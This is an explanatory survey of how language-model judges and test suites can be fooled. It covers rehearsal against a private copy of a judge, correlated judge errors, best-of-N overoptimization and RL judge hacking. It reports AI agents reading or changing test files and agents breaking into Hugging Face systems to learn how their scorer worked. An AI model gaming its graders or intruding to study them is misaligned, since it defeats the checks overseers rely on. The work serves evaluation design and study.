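
OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a grading service the company is phasing out, shows these parts in practice. A developer who wants one language model to grade another specifies the grading model, its instructions, a seed and temperature for its random sampling, and the passing score. The developer can also supply a reference answer, or use test code instead of a model.

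| Part of the judge | Who normally knows it | What a prover gains by knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The operator, if anyone | It can predict verdicts on borderline outputs |
| Choice of outputs or passages to inspect | Nobody until the operator makes the choice | It can put its errors where nobody looks |
| Prompt or rubric | The operator, or everyone if it is public | It learns which faults cost nothing |
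| Held-out tests | The people who wrote them | It can write a program that works only on the tested inputs |
| Weights | The developer, or everyone if the model is open-weight | With the prompt, it can run the judge privately |

The seed looks most like a random tape. A language model writes its verdict piece by piece, choosing each at random from the likely options, and the seed fixes those choices. But the seed matters only when it could change the verdict, so the prover doesn't need to predict it for an output that the judge would accept under every seed.

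The choice of what to inspect is the closest equivalent to a cryptographic verifier's random coins. A monitor that can't read everything can pick passages at random after the prover submits its output, as in the spot check of a report with 10,000 claims.

Held-out tests usually stay the same from one submission to the next, so a prover that sees the verdicts can uncover this fixed hidden sample by trial and error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that the errors of a deployed test suite persist on particular tasks, unlike the random flips that researchers often inject to imitate an unreliable verifier.

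The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They depend on random starting values and the order of the training examples, so training a judge resembles giving a verifier its random tape. The judge then uses the same weights for every output it checks until someone retrains or replaces it.

### Errors that a new seed leaves in place

Suppose a judge passes 4.7% of bad outputs. The spot check of 300 claims has the same error rate, but there every report with 100 false claims has a 4.7% chance of passing. The judge may instead accept the same 47 of every 1,000 bad outputs each time and always reject the rest. A prover with a copy of the judge can then try bad outputs until one passes, which takes about 21 attempts on average. The live judge will pass that output too, whatever its seed.

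A cryptographic verifier's soundness error generally limits the chance that it accepts any given false claim. A judge's false-accept rate is the share of bad outputs it passes, averaged over some collection, so it doesn't limit the chance that the judge passes the worst one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes a corresponding distinction between random and systematic errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is right, while a systematic error depends on the content of the question and the output, such as whether the output contains a particular word. A prover can learn to trigger systematic errors, but it can only benefit from random ones by chance.

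*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) gives the best measurement of how much a judge's errors depend on the sampling seed. Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight judges check 150 answers to reasoning questions, about half of them correct. Each judge decided ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 so that its verdicts could vary. They then computed the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge on the same answer, treating correct and incorrect answers separately. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors depended entirely on the seed, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the seed made no difference.

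Across all the judges and three versions of the prompt, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. With the benchmark's own prompt, the largest judge, which has 32 billion parameters, had a correlation of about 0.72, so ten of its verdicts were worth 1.34 independent ones. By extrapolation, an unlimited number would be worth only 1.39. New seeds help a judge much less than new coins help a cryptographic verifier, because the judge mostly repeats its mistakes.

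The correlation also determines how well rehearsal works. Let transfer be the probability that the live judge accepts a bad output, given that the copy accepted it. If each accepts a share ε of bad outputs and their verdicts on those outputs have correlation ρ, both accept a share ε² + ρε(1 − ε). Dividing by ε gives

transfer = ε + ρ(1 − ε).

With a false-accept rate of 5% and no correlation, transfer is 5% and rehearsal is useless. With the correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured, transfer would be between 53% and 93%. A prover could do better by keeping only outputs that the copy accepts under many seeds. But Zhang and Martinez measured the correlations on ordinary benchmark answers, and they may differ for outputs designed to deceive a judge.

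Larger judges also give stable verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 agent runs eight times on identical input, and all eight verdicts agreed for 705 runs (91.1%). This is weaker evidence about errors, because the agreement rate doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and mistakes may be more common among the 69 runs with differing verdicts.

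### How much a different judge changes

If the weights act as the tape, switching to a judge from another company may not give an operator independent coins, because different models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Changing the wording of the prompt or the temperature barely affected the result.

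Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and chose many pairs on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, the nine models were also worth only about two independent votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap. Their ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined errors that one specialised judge made with high confidence. Three language models repeated those errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The text of the criterion may have clearly pointed to one answer while the human label departed from it, in which case the judges'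 agreement came more from following the same instruction than from sharing a flaw.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much changing the judge helps. If false accepts were as strongly correlated as errors in general, and the false-accept rate were again 5%, a prover that rehearsed on one model and then faced another would have a transfer of 25% at a correlation of 0.21 and 42% at 0.39. Replacing the weights therefore protects the operator much better than changing the seed, but the prover is still five to eight times as likely to succeed as it would be against an independent judge.

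Being a copy is thus a matter of degree. Another company's model can serve as a partial copy of a judge if the two accept some of the same bad outputs, even when they share no weights, prompt or seed.

### Which guarantees a language model cannot inherit

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out the conditions a check must meet before a series of passed checks can justify accepting a claim. Their example is a conference schedule that a language model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap, and in each round checks one at random against fixed records. With 20 requirements, a schedule with a conflict passes a round with probability at most 0.95, whatever the model replies.

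The organiser starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by 0.95 after every pass. A single failure ends the review. To keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, the organiser accepts only once the value reaches 20, which takes 59 passes if every check is done correctly. The coins here are the random choices of requirement, which the organiser records privately.

The argument requires the limit of 0.95 to hold for every false claim after every possible conversation, though the rounds need not be independent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a language model can serve as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit, whatever strategy the prover uses. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer every time, the correct limit for that answer is 1. Dividing by 1 leaves the evidence unchanged, so no number of passes would justify accepting the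 answer.

A measured failure rate can't replace that limit. Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the verifier and could challenge each defence for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when the instructions also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance.

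The 9.1% is not a limit on the error for every claim, so running the whole review twice would not necessarily reduce the error to 0.8%. Each question ran only once per condition, so nobody knows whether Haiku would accept the same 18 answers again. If it would, the second review would catch none of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two scripted strategies do not represent every strategy a prover could use.

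Judges can also reject true claims. On a set of harder questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of its right ones, so acceptance in that run was no reason to believe an answer.

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) designed the dialogue used in these tests. In *Trust but Verify*, they state that formal soundness and completeness do not carry over to frozen language models, whose weights no longer change. They treat acceptance as a statistical signal of which answers to trust. They also hide the verifier's reasoning from the prover, which makes it harder for the prover to fit its answers to what that verifier tends to accept. Hiding the reasoning would not stop a prover that has a copy of the verifier, because it could study the copy's behavior in private.

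In one version of their protocol, a prover whose answer fails gets up to five more attempts, along with a summary of the failed ones. This can help an honest prover correct itself. But because the judge is frozen, the attempts resemble resets more than fresh retries, and a dishonest prover could use the summary to learn what the judge overlooks.

### How a prover comes to have a copy

The simplest way to get a copy of an AI judge is to download one. All seven judges that Zhang and Martinez tested are open-weight models that run on a single graphics processor, and the benchmark's judging prompt is public. Anyone who runs one of these models with that prompt has a copy of the judge that lacks only the seed, and the correlations show that the seed matters little.

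If the prover and the judge are the same network, the prover already has a copy of the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable verifiers, covers training methods in which a model grades its own work, for instance by treating its most frequent answer as correct. Sedoc and colleagues also tested a variant in which one response contains both the prover's argument and the verifier's verdict. A mistaken belief that leads such a prover to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer, so it doesn't have to search for outputs that deceive the judge.

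Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but accepts every error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a judge accepts the errors that the model it checks actually makes. A judge built on a different model helps only if its errors differ, and even then both can make the same mistake if they rely on the same outdated source.

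A prover that can only send outputs to the judge can collect the verdicts and train a smaller model to predict them. The smaller model has different weights, so its usefulness for rehearsal depends on whether it accepts the same bad outputs as the judge. A model trained directly against the judge may not need an imitation, because it learns during training which outputs score well.

Finally, the operator may leave the judge where the prover can reach it. An AI coding agent often works on a machine that also holds the test code, the expected answers or the scoring program. Reading these files gives the agent a copy of the judge, sometimes including the hidden tests. Changing them is worse, and Gupta and Joshi list this kind of access as one of four ways errors enter training. Soundness theorems don't cover such changes, since they all assume that the verifier runs its own program.

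In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their results, but OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

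### When access helps honest work

Honest provers can also want to know how a check works. Programmers run tests before they submit their code, and they would submit more mistakes if they couldn't. OpenAI advises developers to have graders give gradual scores instead of a pass or fail, because gradual scores provide information about which changes matter during training. On this view, hiding the judge protects the operator from dishonest provers but harms honest ones.

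Keeping a checker private has a real drawback, partly because verifiers also reject good work. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the reference but written differently. A prover can avoid this kind of rejection if it is given the required format, for example by writing "0.5" instead of "1/2". The operator only has to publish that format and can keep the rest of the checker private.

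Whether access to the verdicts helps a prover depends on which answers the checker accepts. Suppose 20% of an honest prover's drafts are right, and it submits the first one the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. With that checker, every submitted draft would be right. A language model judging the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rehearsing against that judge would still raise the share of correct submissions from 20% to about 38%, so even a poor judge is useful to an honest prover.

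That calculation assumes that the drafts are honest attempts. A prover that aims only to pass will look for drafts that the judge wrongly accepts, and the 33.6% no longer applies to its submissions. The objection from honest use therefore holds fully only where passing the check and doing the work properly are nearly the same thing, because even a prover that knows the whole procedure then has no easier way to pass than doing the work properly.

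Checkers that compare a final answer with a reference come close to this in mathematics. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct. The exceptions include a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. The prover must not see the reference, because it could then copy the answer.

Proof checkers such as Lean come closer still, but Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone must check that the statement expresses the intended problem, because a prover that writes its own statement can choose an easier problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found vacuously true statements in existing benchmarks.

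Programmers' tests are less exact. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an attacker found a repair known to be wrong that passed every test. Running the tests benefits a programmer, who avoids such repairs because the software needs to work, but an AI model rewarded for passing them doesn't have that reason to avoid a wrong repair.

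## Searching for answers that a copy accepts

To get a wrong repair past a test suite, a prover must first find one that passes. If it searches with a private copy of the tests, or of any other judge, the search succeeds when the copy accepts a bad output and the live judge then accepts it too.

### Search and transfer

Suppose the copy accepts a share p of the bad outputs that the prover tries. If the trials are independent, the copy rejects all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N, so the search succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Multiplying by the transfer gives the chance that the prover finds a bad output and gets it past the live judge:

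success = transfer × (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With p = 0.001 and N = 5,000, the search succeeds 99.3% of the time. An identical live judge, with the same weights, prompt and sampling seed, accepts whatever the copy accepted, so the prover's overall chance is also 99.3%. With a transfer of 0.3, the overall chance is 29.8%. If the two judges' errors are independent, it is 0.1%, the same as without rehearsal.

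A transfer of 0.3 is plausible for a judge from another company. At this error rate, it corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3, which is between Kohli's average and that of Hossain and colleagues.

| Private trials | Identical live judge | Transfer of 0.3 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 19.0% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

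The table assumes that both judges accept 0.1% of bad outputs, and that a prover whose search fails submits a rejected output anyway.

No matter how long the prover searches, a single submission can't succeed with a probability higher than the transfer, but retries against the live judge can raise the overall chance of success above it. If the transfer is 0.3 and the live verdicts are independent, a prover that can submit five different outputs the copy accepts has an 83% chance of getting at least one past the live judge.

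When the copy is identical to the judge, only a very low p helps. For 5,000 trials to have less than a 1% chance of success, the judge must accept at most about two bad outputs in a million. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, an operator would have to test about 1.5 million bad outputs without a false accept.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) provides the closest evidence on transfer. It analyses published verdicts by eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers. If they had erred independently at that rate, six or more of them would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time. Six or more accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. A judge drawn at random from the eight has at least a three in four chance of accepting any answer in that third.

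The answers were a model's ordinary mistakes, which nobody had selected with a copy, and a prover might face a judge outside the eight, so the figures don't measure how often rehearsed outputs transfer. They do show how a majority vote can fail. When Iyengar replaced one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, acceptance of wrong MATH-500 answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting makes the view held by most judges more likely to prevail, so it protects the operator only against bad outputs that most of them would reject.

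### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

A judge that accepts each bad output with probability p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of making no errors in a test of 1,000 bad outputs. But someone who privately tries 5,000 bad outputs on a copy of the judge will almost always find one that it accepts.

Accuracy also mixes two kinds of error. Suppose a test set contains 500 good and 500 bad outputs. One judge's only mistakes are rejecting 50 of the good ones, and another's are accepting 50 of the bad ones. Both are 95% accurate. If those error rates hold in general, a search for a bad output that the judge accepts never succeeds against the first judge and takes ten trials on average against the second.

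In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) analysed this for a generator that makes honest attempts and submits the first one the verifier accepts. The result depends on how often the generator is right and on the shares of right and wrong answers the verifier accepts. One of their measures, Youden's index, is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. It is 0.9 for both judges in the example, so it doesn't separate them for a prover that submits only bad outputs, where only false accepts matter.

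The average false-accept rate can mislead too, because it may hide large differences between tasks. Iyengar shows this with right answers instead of false accepts. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, an open-weight Llama model has an average success rate of 27% per try. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

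The same thing can happen with false accepts. A judge might accept 10% of bad outputs on one task in a hundred and none on the rest. Its average rate would again be 0.001, but 5,000 trials would succeed on only 1% of tasks instead of 99.3%. This helps the operator if somebody else assigns the tasks. A prover that can choose its own task will pick one where the judge accepts 10% of bad outputs, and will need about ten trials.

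The rate also depends on which model writes the outputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests when they come from models that solve more problems. Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and used a more thorough set of tests to decide which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. An estimate based on Vicuna-7B's programs would therefore have been far too low for GPT-4o's.

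### How strongly best-of-N selects

Many judges return a score instead of a verdict. A prover can then use best-of-N, drawing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how far this moves the result from an ordinary output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the selected output is under selection than without it. For best-of-N it is

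log N − (N − 1)/N,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The formula follows from giving each output a rank u, the share of ordinary outputs that score below it. An ordinary output's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the best of N, which is log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

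This gives 0.19 nats for N = 2, about 6.6 for N = 2,048 and about 10 for N = 60,000. Once N is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats.

The formula assumes that ties and repeats are negligible. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives an upper bound that also covers outputs the model produces often. If the model already produces the highest-scoring output half the time, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the prover draws. A large N therefore shifts the output distribution much less when answers are short and standard than when they are long and varied.

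At N = 2,048, the selected output lies, on average, in the top 0.05% by the judge's score. The result therefore depends on how often the outputs the judge scores highest are good, and the judge's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to that. Iyengar compared choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers with letting language-model judges choose. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges' choices. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for picking any answer a single judge had accepted.

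### The gold score rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of how selection affects quality. Human ratings were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters, and its score counted as the gold score. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimized responses against these smaller models.

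As N grew, the judge's own score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level, with

gold score = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the judge's errors undo the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so best-of-N degrades an output slowly. If the peak came at N = 100, the gain would vanish only at about N = 5 million.

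They chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. Larger judges had higher peaks, and more training data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments varied the amount of data but did not yield an explicit law for its effect.

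Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the judge's scores doesn't explain the fall. If the judge's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, some answers would be selected partly because of noise, but the gold score would still rise on average with the judge's score.

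These experiments used a model's output as the gold score, so they don't measure the gap between a rater's label and what the rater wants. All the models were from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues considered them too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### A learned verifier against an execution check

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, repeated the experiment in a setting where correctness is easy to check. Their programs are strings of up to six instructions, chosen from six simple operations such as "add 1" and "square". Each of 60 tasks has a hidden program, and a candidate's gold score is the share of eight inputs on which its output matches the hidden program's. One verifier runs the candidate to measure the gold score exactly. The other is a simple regression, trained on 1,000 random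 programs for each task, that predicts the score from how often each instruction and each pair of neighboring instructions occurs.

Randomly chosen programs had an average gold score of 0.079. Selecting from 2,048 candidates with the execution check raised the average to 0.831. With the learned verifier, the average peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, only slightly better than random choice, even though the verifier's own scores for the programs it selected kept rising.

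The setting is tiny and the learned verifier is very simple. Reddy and Karmakar therefore ran a larger version with ten instructions, about 10 billion possible programs and 120 tasks, and fixed ten predictions in advance. Three failed, including the prediction that the gold score of the simple verifier's choices would again collapse. It levelled off instead, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could be due to chance. With a stronger learned verifier, which used 359 features, the score kept rising up to 4,096 candidates, where it reached 0.357.

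With 4,096 candidates, selection by the simple learned verifier achieved 32% of the gold score that selection by execution achieved, and selection by the stronger one achieved 59%. The gold score therefore doesn't necessarily fall at this level of selection pressure, but much of the extra search was wasted.

Reddy and Karmakar also tested language models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 programs for each problem in HumanEval and in MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the programs without running them, and the problems' own tests provided the gold score. As the number of candidates on MBPP rose from 2 to 32, the gold score of Haiku's choices fell from 83.5% to 72.9% of the best available. The gold score of Sonnet's choices fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

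Those results cover 60 MBPP problems, and the HumanEval comparison covers only 18, because all the candidates did equally well on many problems. With at most 32 candidates, the pressure stayed below 2.5 nats.

The programs included severe false accepts even though nobody had asked for deceptive code. For each problem, Reddy and Karmakar looked for the candidate that Haiku had most overrated. These candidates' scores were on average 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. On 13% of the usable problems, Haiku gave at least 0.8 to a program whose gold score was 0.2 or less. Finding these programs required both the test results and the judge's scores, but a prover that can run its own code has both.

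Making the judge's scores more accurate on average made its overrating of the worst cases larger. Reddy and Karmakar fitted a curve that converted Haiku's scores into expected test results, which cut the average error on new problems by 30%. But the curve kept the programs in the same order, so it couldn't change which one scored highest. Because Haiku had underrated most programs, the correction raised its scores, and the average overrating of the worst cases grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

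### Frozen and refitted verifiers

An operator can also respond by retraining the verifier on the outputs it selects. Reddy and Karmakar used the six-instruction programs to compare a frozen verifier with one they refitted after each round. In each of ten rounds, the verifier picked the 32 programs it rated highest from 512 new ones. To refit the second verifier, they ran its 32 picks, added the results to the training data and trained it again. The gold score of the frozen verifier's top choice fell from 0.154 to 0.125, while the refitted verifier's rose to 0.306.

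In another test, the prover started from one program and repeatedly made small changes, keeping those that the verifier scored highest. This resembles the resetting prover that adds its lies in batches, since every verdict guides the next attempt. Against the frozen verifier, the search got stuck within about 15 steps on programs that the verifier overrated, with a gold score of 0.178. Refitting the verifier every 25 steps raised the final gold score to 0.297 but took up to 250 program runs. Search guided by the execution check reached 0.869.

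Refitting also helped in most of the larger tests, even against a search that detected each refit and switched to programs unlike any the operator had checked. The frozen verifier overrated that search's best program by 0.26 on average, and the refitted one by 0.04. Refitting did not improve the gold score in one of the three kinds of search. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to their search program, which kept comparing new candidates with a score from before the refit.

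The benefit came from labeling programs the verifier had selected. In the small setting, 150 of these labels improved the verifier more than 1,500 labels on random programs. This advantage disappeared when a single verifier had to judge real Python code across many problems. In the experiments with language-model judges, refitting did not improve the selected programs, partly because the frozen judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of 40 problems.

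In all of these experiments, a single verifier both guided the search and made the final choice. The experiments measure how bad the verifier's favored outputs become, but not how often a different live verifier would accept them. Refitting the verifier makes an old copy less useful to a prover, but how much less depends on how well answers found against the old version transfer to the new one, which these experiments didn't measure.

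### Answers that pass only after many tries

Honest provers search too, and they can get a wrong answer accepted without intending to. In the earlier example of an honest prover and a language-model judge, the prover submits a right answer 17% of the time if it writes only one draft and 36% of the time if it writes up to five. No number of drafts takes this above 38%, the share of accepted drafts that are right. Stroebl and colleagues make the general point that resampling can't remove this ceiling, because it can't lower the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer. When they counted the harm from wrong submissions on programming problems, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

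The ceiling is the same for the first draft and the hundredth as long as the problem stays the same. Across many problems, however, a late pass is a bad sign, as Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, show with Bayes' rule. Let a be the chance that a draft is right, and let the verifier accept every right answer and a share p of wrong ones. An accepted draft is then wrong with probability

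(1 − a)p / (a + (1 − a)p).

If a copy accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones (p = 0.05), an accepted answer has about a 5% chance of being wrong on a problem the model solves half the time, and about a 49% chance on one it solves 5% of the time. A long run of rejections suggests that the model rarely solves the problem.

Rao and colleagues assume that every value of a between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. If the first draft to pass comes on attempt N, the probability that it is a false accept then simplifies to pN/(1 + pN). With p = 0.05, this probability is 5% on the first attempt, 29% on the eighth and 50% on the twentieth. With p = 0.001, a first pass on attempt 5,000 would be false 83% of the time.

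To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, write up to eight solutions to each problem in a set of mathematics problems. A simple verifier compared each final answer with the reference answer. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and one failure. Mathematicians with doctorates then checked 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from.

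| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that the mathematicians found wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, but with 100 solutions in each group, the step from 28% to 35% could be. Two language models that checked larger samples found the same trend but reported errors less than half as often. One model's figure rose from 7% in the first group to 13% in the last, and the other's rose from 12% to 24%.

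These rates look far too high for a verifier that compares final answers, since such verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer in the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed. The rates are probably higher because solutions with unsound reasoning counted as wrong even if the final answer was right. The two language models were instructed to fail such solutions, but a verifier that checks only the final answer can't detect them.

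A live judge can't make the same allowance for late passes, because it sees one submission and can't tell whether the prover found it on the first private trial or the five-thousandth.

In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20% of the problems and used accepted solutions to train Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. The model produced a solution matching a false reference in 4.3% of cases with two drafts per problem and in 28.1% with 16. The search formula gives nearly the same increase. If each draft has about a 2.2% chance of matching, the chance of at least one match is 4.3% with two drafts and 29.6% with 16. Yet after four rounds of training, the model with 16 drafts was more accurate, at 19.1% against 12.7%, because two drafts had yielded too few usable solutions to learn from.

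## Training a model against a fixed judge

Rao and colleagues trained a model for four rounds on drafts that a verifier had accepted. Reinforcement learning repeats a similar loop hundreds or thousands of times. At each step the prover, here the model in training, writes several outputs for each prompt. The judge scores them, and a training algorithm changes the prover's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If nobody updates the judge, the prover faces the same judge at every step, much as a resetting prover faces a verifier that reuses the same random tape.

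One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each output with the others written for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong and the judge accepts one of them. The accepted answer gets a value of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so the update makes the false accept more likely. Because the update depends only on the scores, if one of the other answers had been right and the judge had accepted it too, both accepted answers would have received the same value.

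Training against a fixed judge lets the prover rehearse even if it doesn't aim for a high score or represent the judge's existence. Unlike best-of-N, which starts over on every prompt, training stores what it finds in the weights, so a trick that passes on one prompt can spread to others, and the finished model can produce it on the first attempt.

Optimizing against a fixed judge can exploit the judge's flaws without changing the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions and kept the versions that a fixed judge scored higher. The judge heavily favored certain keywords, so the program ended up telling the model to open every explanation with boilerplate full of them, which raised the score but added nothing to the content.

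### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, measured how training a prover against a judge changes the judge's false-accept rate. Wang trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward came from one of eight frozen judges, which saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training.

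The table gives results for the smaller prover with five of the judges. The accuracy figures come from 200 new problems.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy before training | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
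| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |

Three of these judges began with false-accept rates of 27% or 28% and ended with rates from 76% to 89%. The rate measured on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to the rate after training. Larger judges were more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, but even the most resistant, Qwen2.5-7B, came to accept about half of the wrong answers.

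The accepted answers were fluent solutions that each contained a mistake. They had no strange symbols or pleas to the judge. In one, the prover added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted it.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. Wang found hardly any rise. Across twelve pairings of prover and judge, average accuracy on new problems never improved by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the larger prover gained 5.4 points, so the judge had been limiting its accuracy. The smaller prover gained only 2.2 points when rewarded for correct answers, which could be chance, and its lack of progress may have had other causes.

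Accuracy on the training outputs rose in eleven of the twelve pairings, which could easily mislead an operator. The prover generates those outputs with some randomness, and training mostly made it produce the answer that was already most likely more consistently. After 50 steps against Qwen2.5-3B, the accuracy of the larger prover's random samples on new problems rose by 23 points. The accuracy of its most likely answers rose by 3.5 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

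The models are small, and each pairing had only two to four runs. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI system, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and that he checked the results.

### Small judges that imitated a large one

A request for an essay or advice has no reference answer, so the operator depends on a judge throughout. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, studied this case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores.

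Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to imitate the text in which gpt-oss-120b worked out its scores. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained two without this text, using only whether their final scores were right.

The provers were three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each trained against one small judge for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 outputs per step, so the judge scored more than 1.2 million outputs in a full run. If an untrained prover hit a judge's blind spot once in a million outputs on average, it would have about a 71% chance of hitting it at least once in that many outputs.

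Before any of this training, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary responses. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

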